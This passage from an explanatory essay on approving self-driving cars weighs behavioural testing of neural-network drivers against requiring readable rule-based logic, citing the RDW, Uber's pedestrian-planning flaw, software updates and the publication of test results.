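Licensing authorities also judge human drivers by behaviour, because an examiner can't inspect a learner's brain. But examiners know a great deal about how people see and react, so a short driving test supports broader conclusions about a person than about a network. A hidden weakness in a network also affects every car with the same software, not just one. Authorities therefore need far more behavioural evidence for a network than for a learner, and they need to keep collecting it.

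### The case for requiring readable logic

Tests can only sample situations, and the dangerous ones may be rare. RDW could have run 1,000 tests without including the combination of conditions that makes the network fail. When the logic is readable, an assessor can search for faults in situations that nobody has tested. An assessor who read Uber's logic could have found that it assigned no goal to pedestrians away from crosswalks. The 50% speed setting could also be criticized before anyone had crashed at the higher speed.

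Updates strengthen this argument. Retraining can change a network's behaviour in any situation, so an authority can't be certain which of its old test results still apply. Repeating all 3,000 hours of testing for every update would be impractical. With a rule-based planner, the assessor can see which lines have changed and begin testing there. Some testing is still necessary, because a changed rule may interact with the others in unexpected ways.

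An authority could require readable logic only for a few limits, such as the minimum following distance and the maximum speed, and judge the rest of the car by its behaviour. The manufacturer could keep its network, and the authority could check those limits by calculation. Perception errors could still occur, and someone would have to set the limits so that they don't cause needless braking.

Readable logic alone would also not make an approval public, because a company could treat its rules as a trade secret, as Tesla does with its test documents. RDW could publish its scenarios, measures and results without releasing any of the network's parameters. Tesla might object that even test results reveal something to competitors, but publication would let outsiders check whether the tests support the approval, as Olleja and colleagues did with the simulated drivers in Regulation 157.
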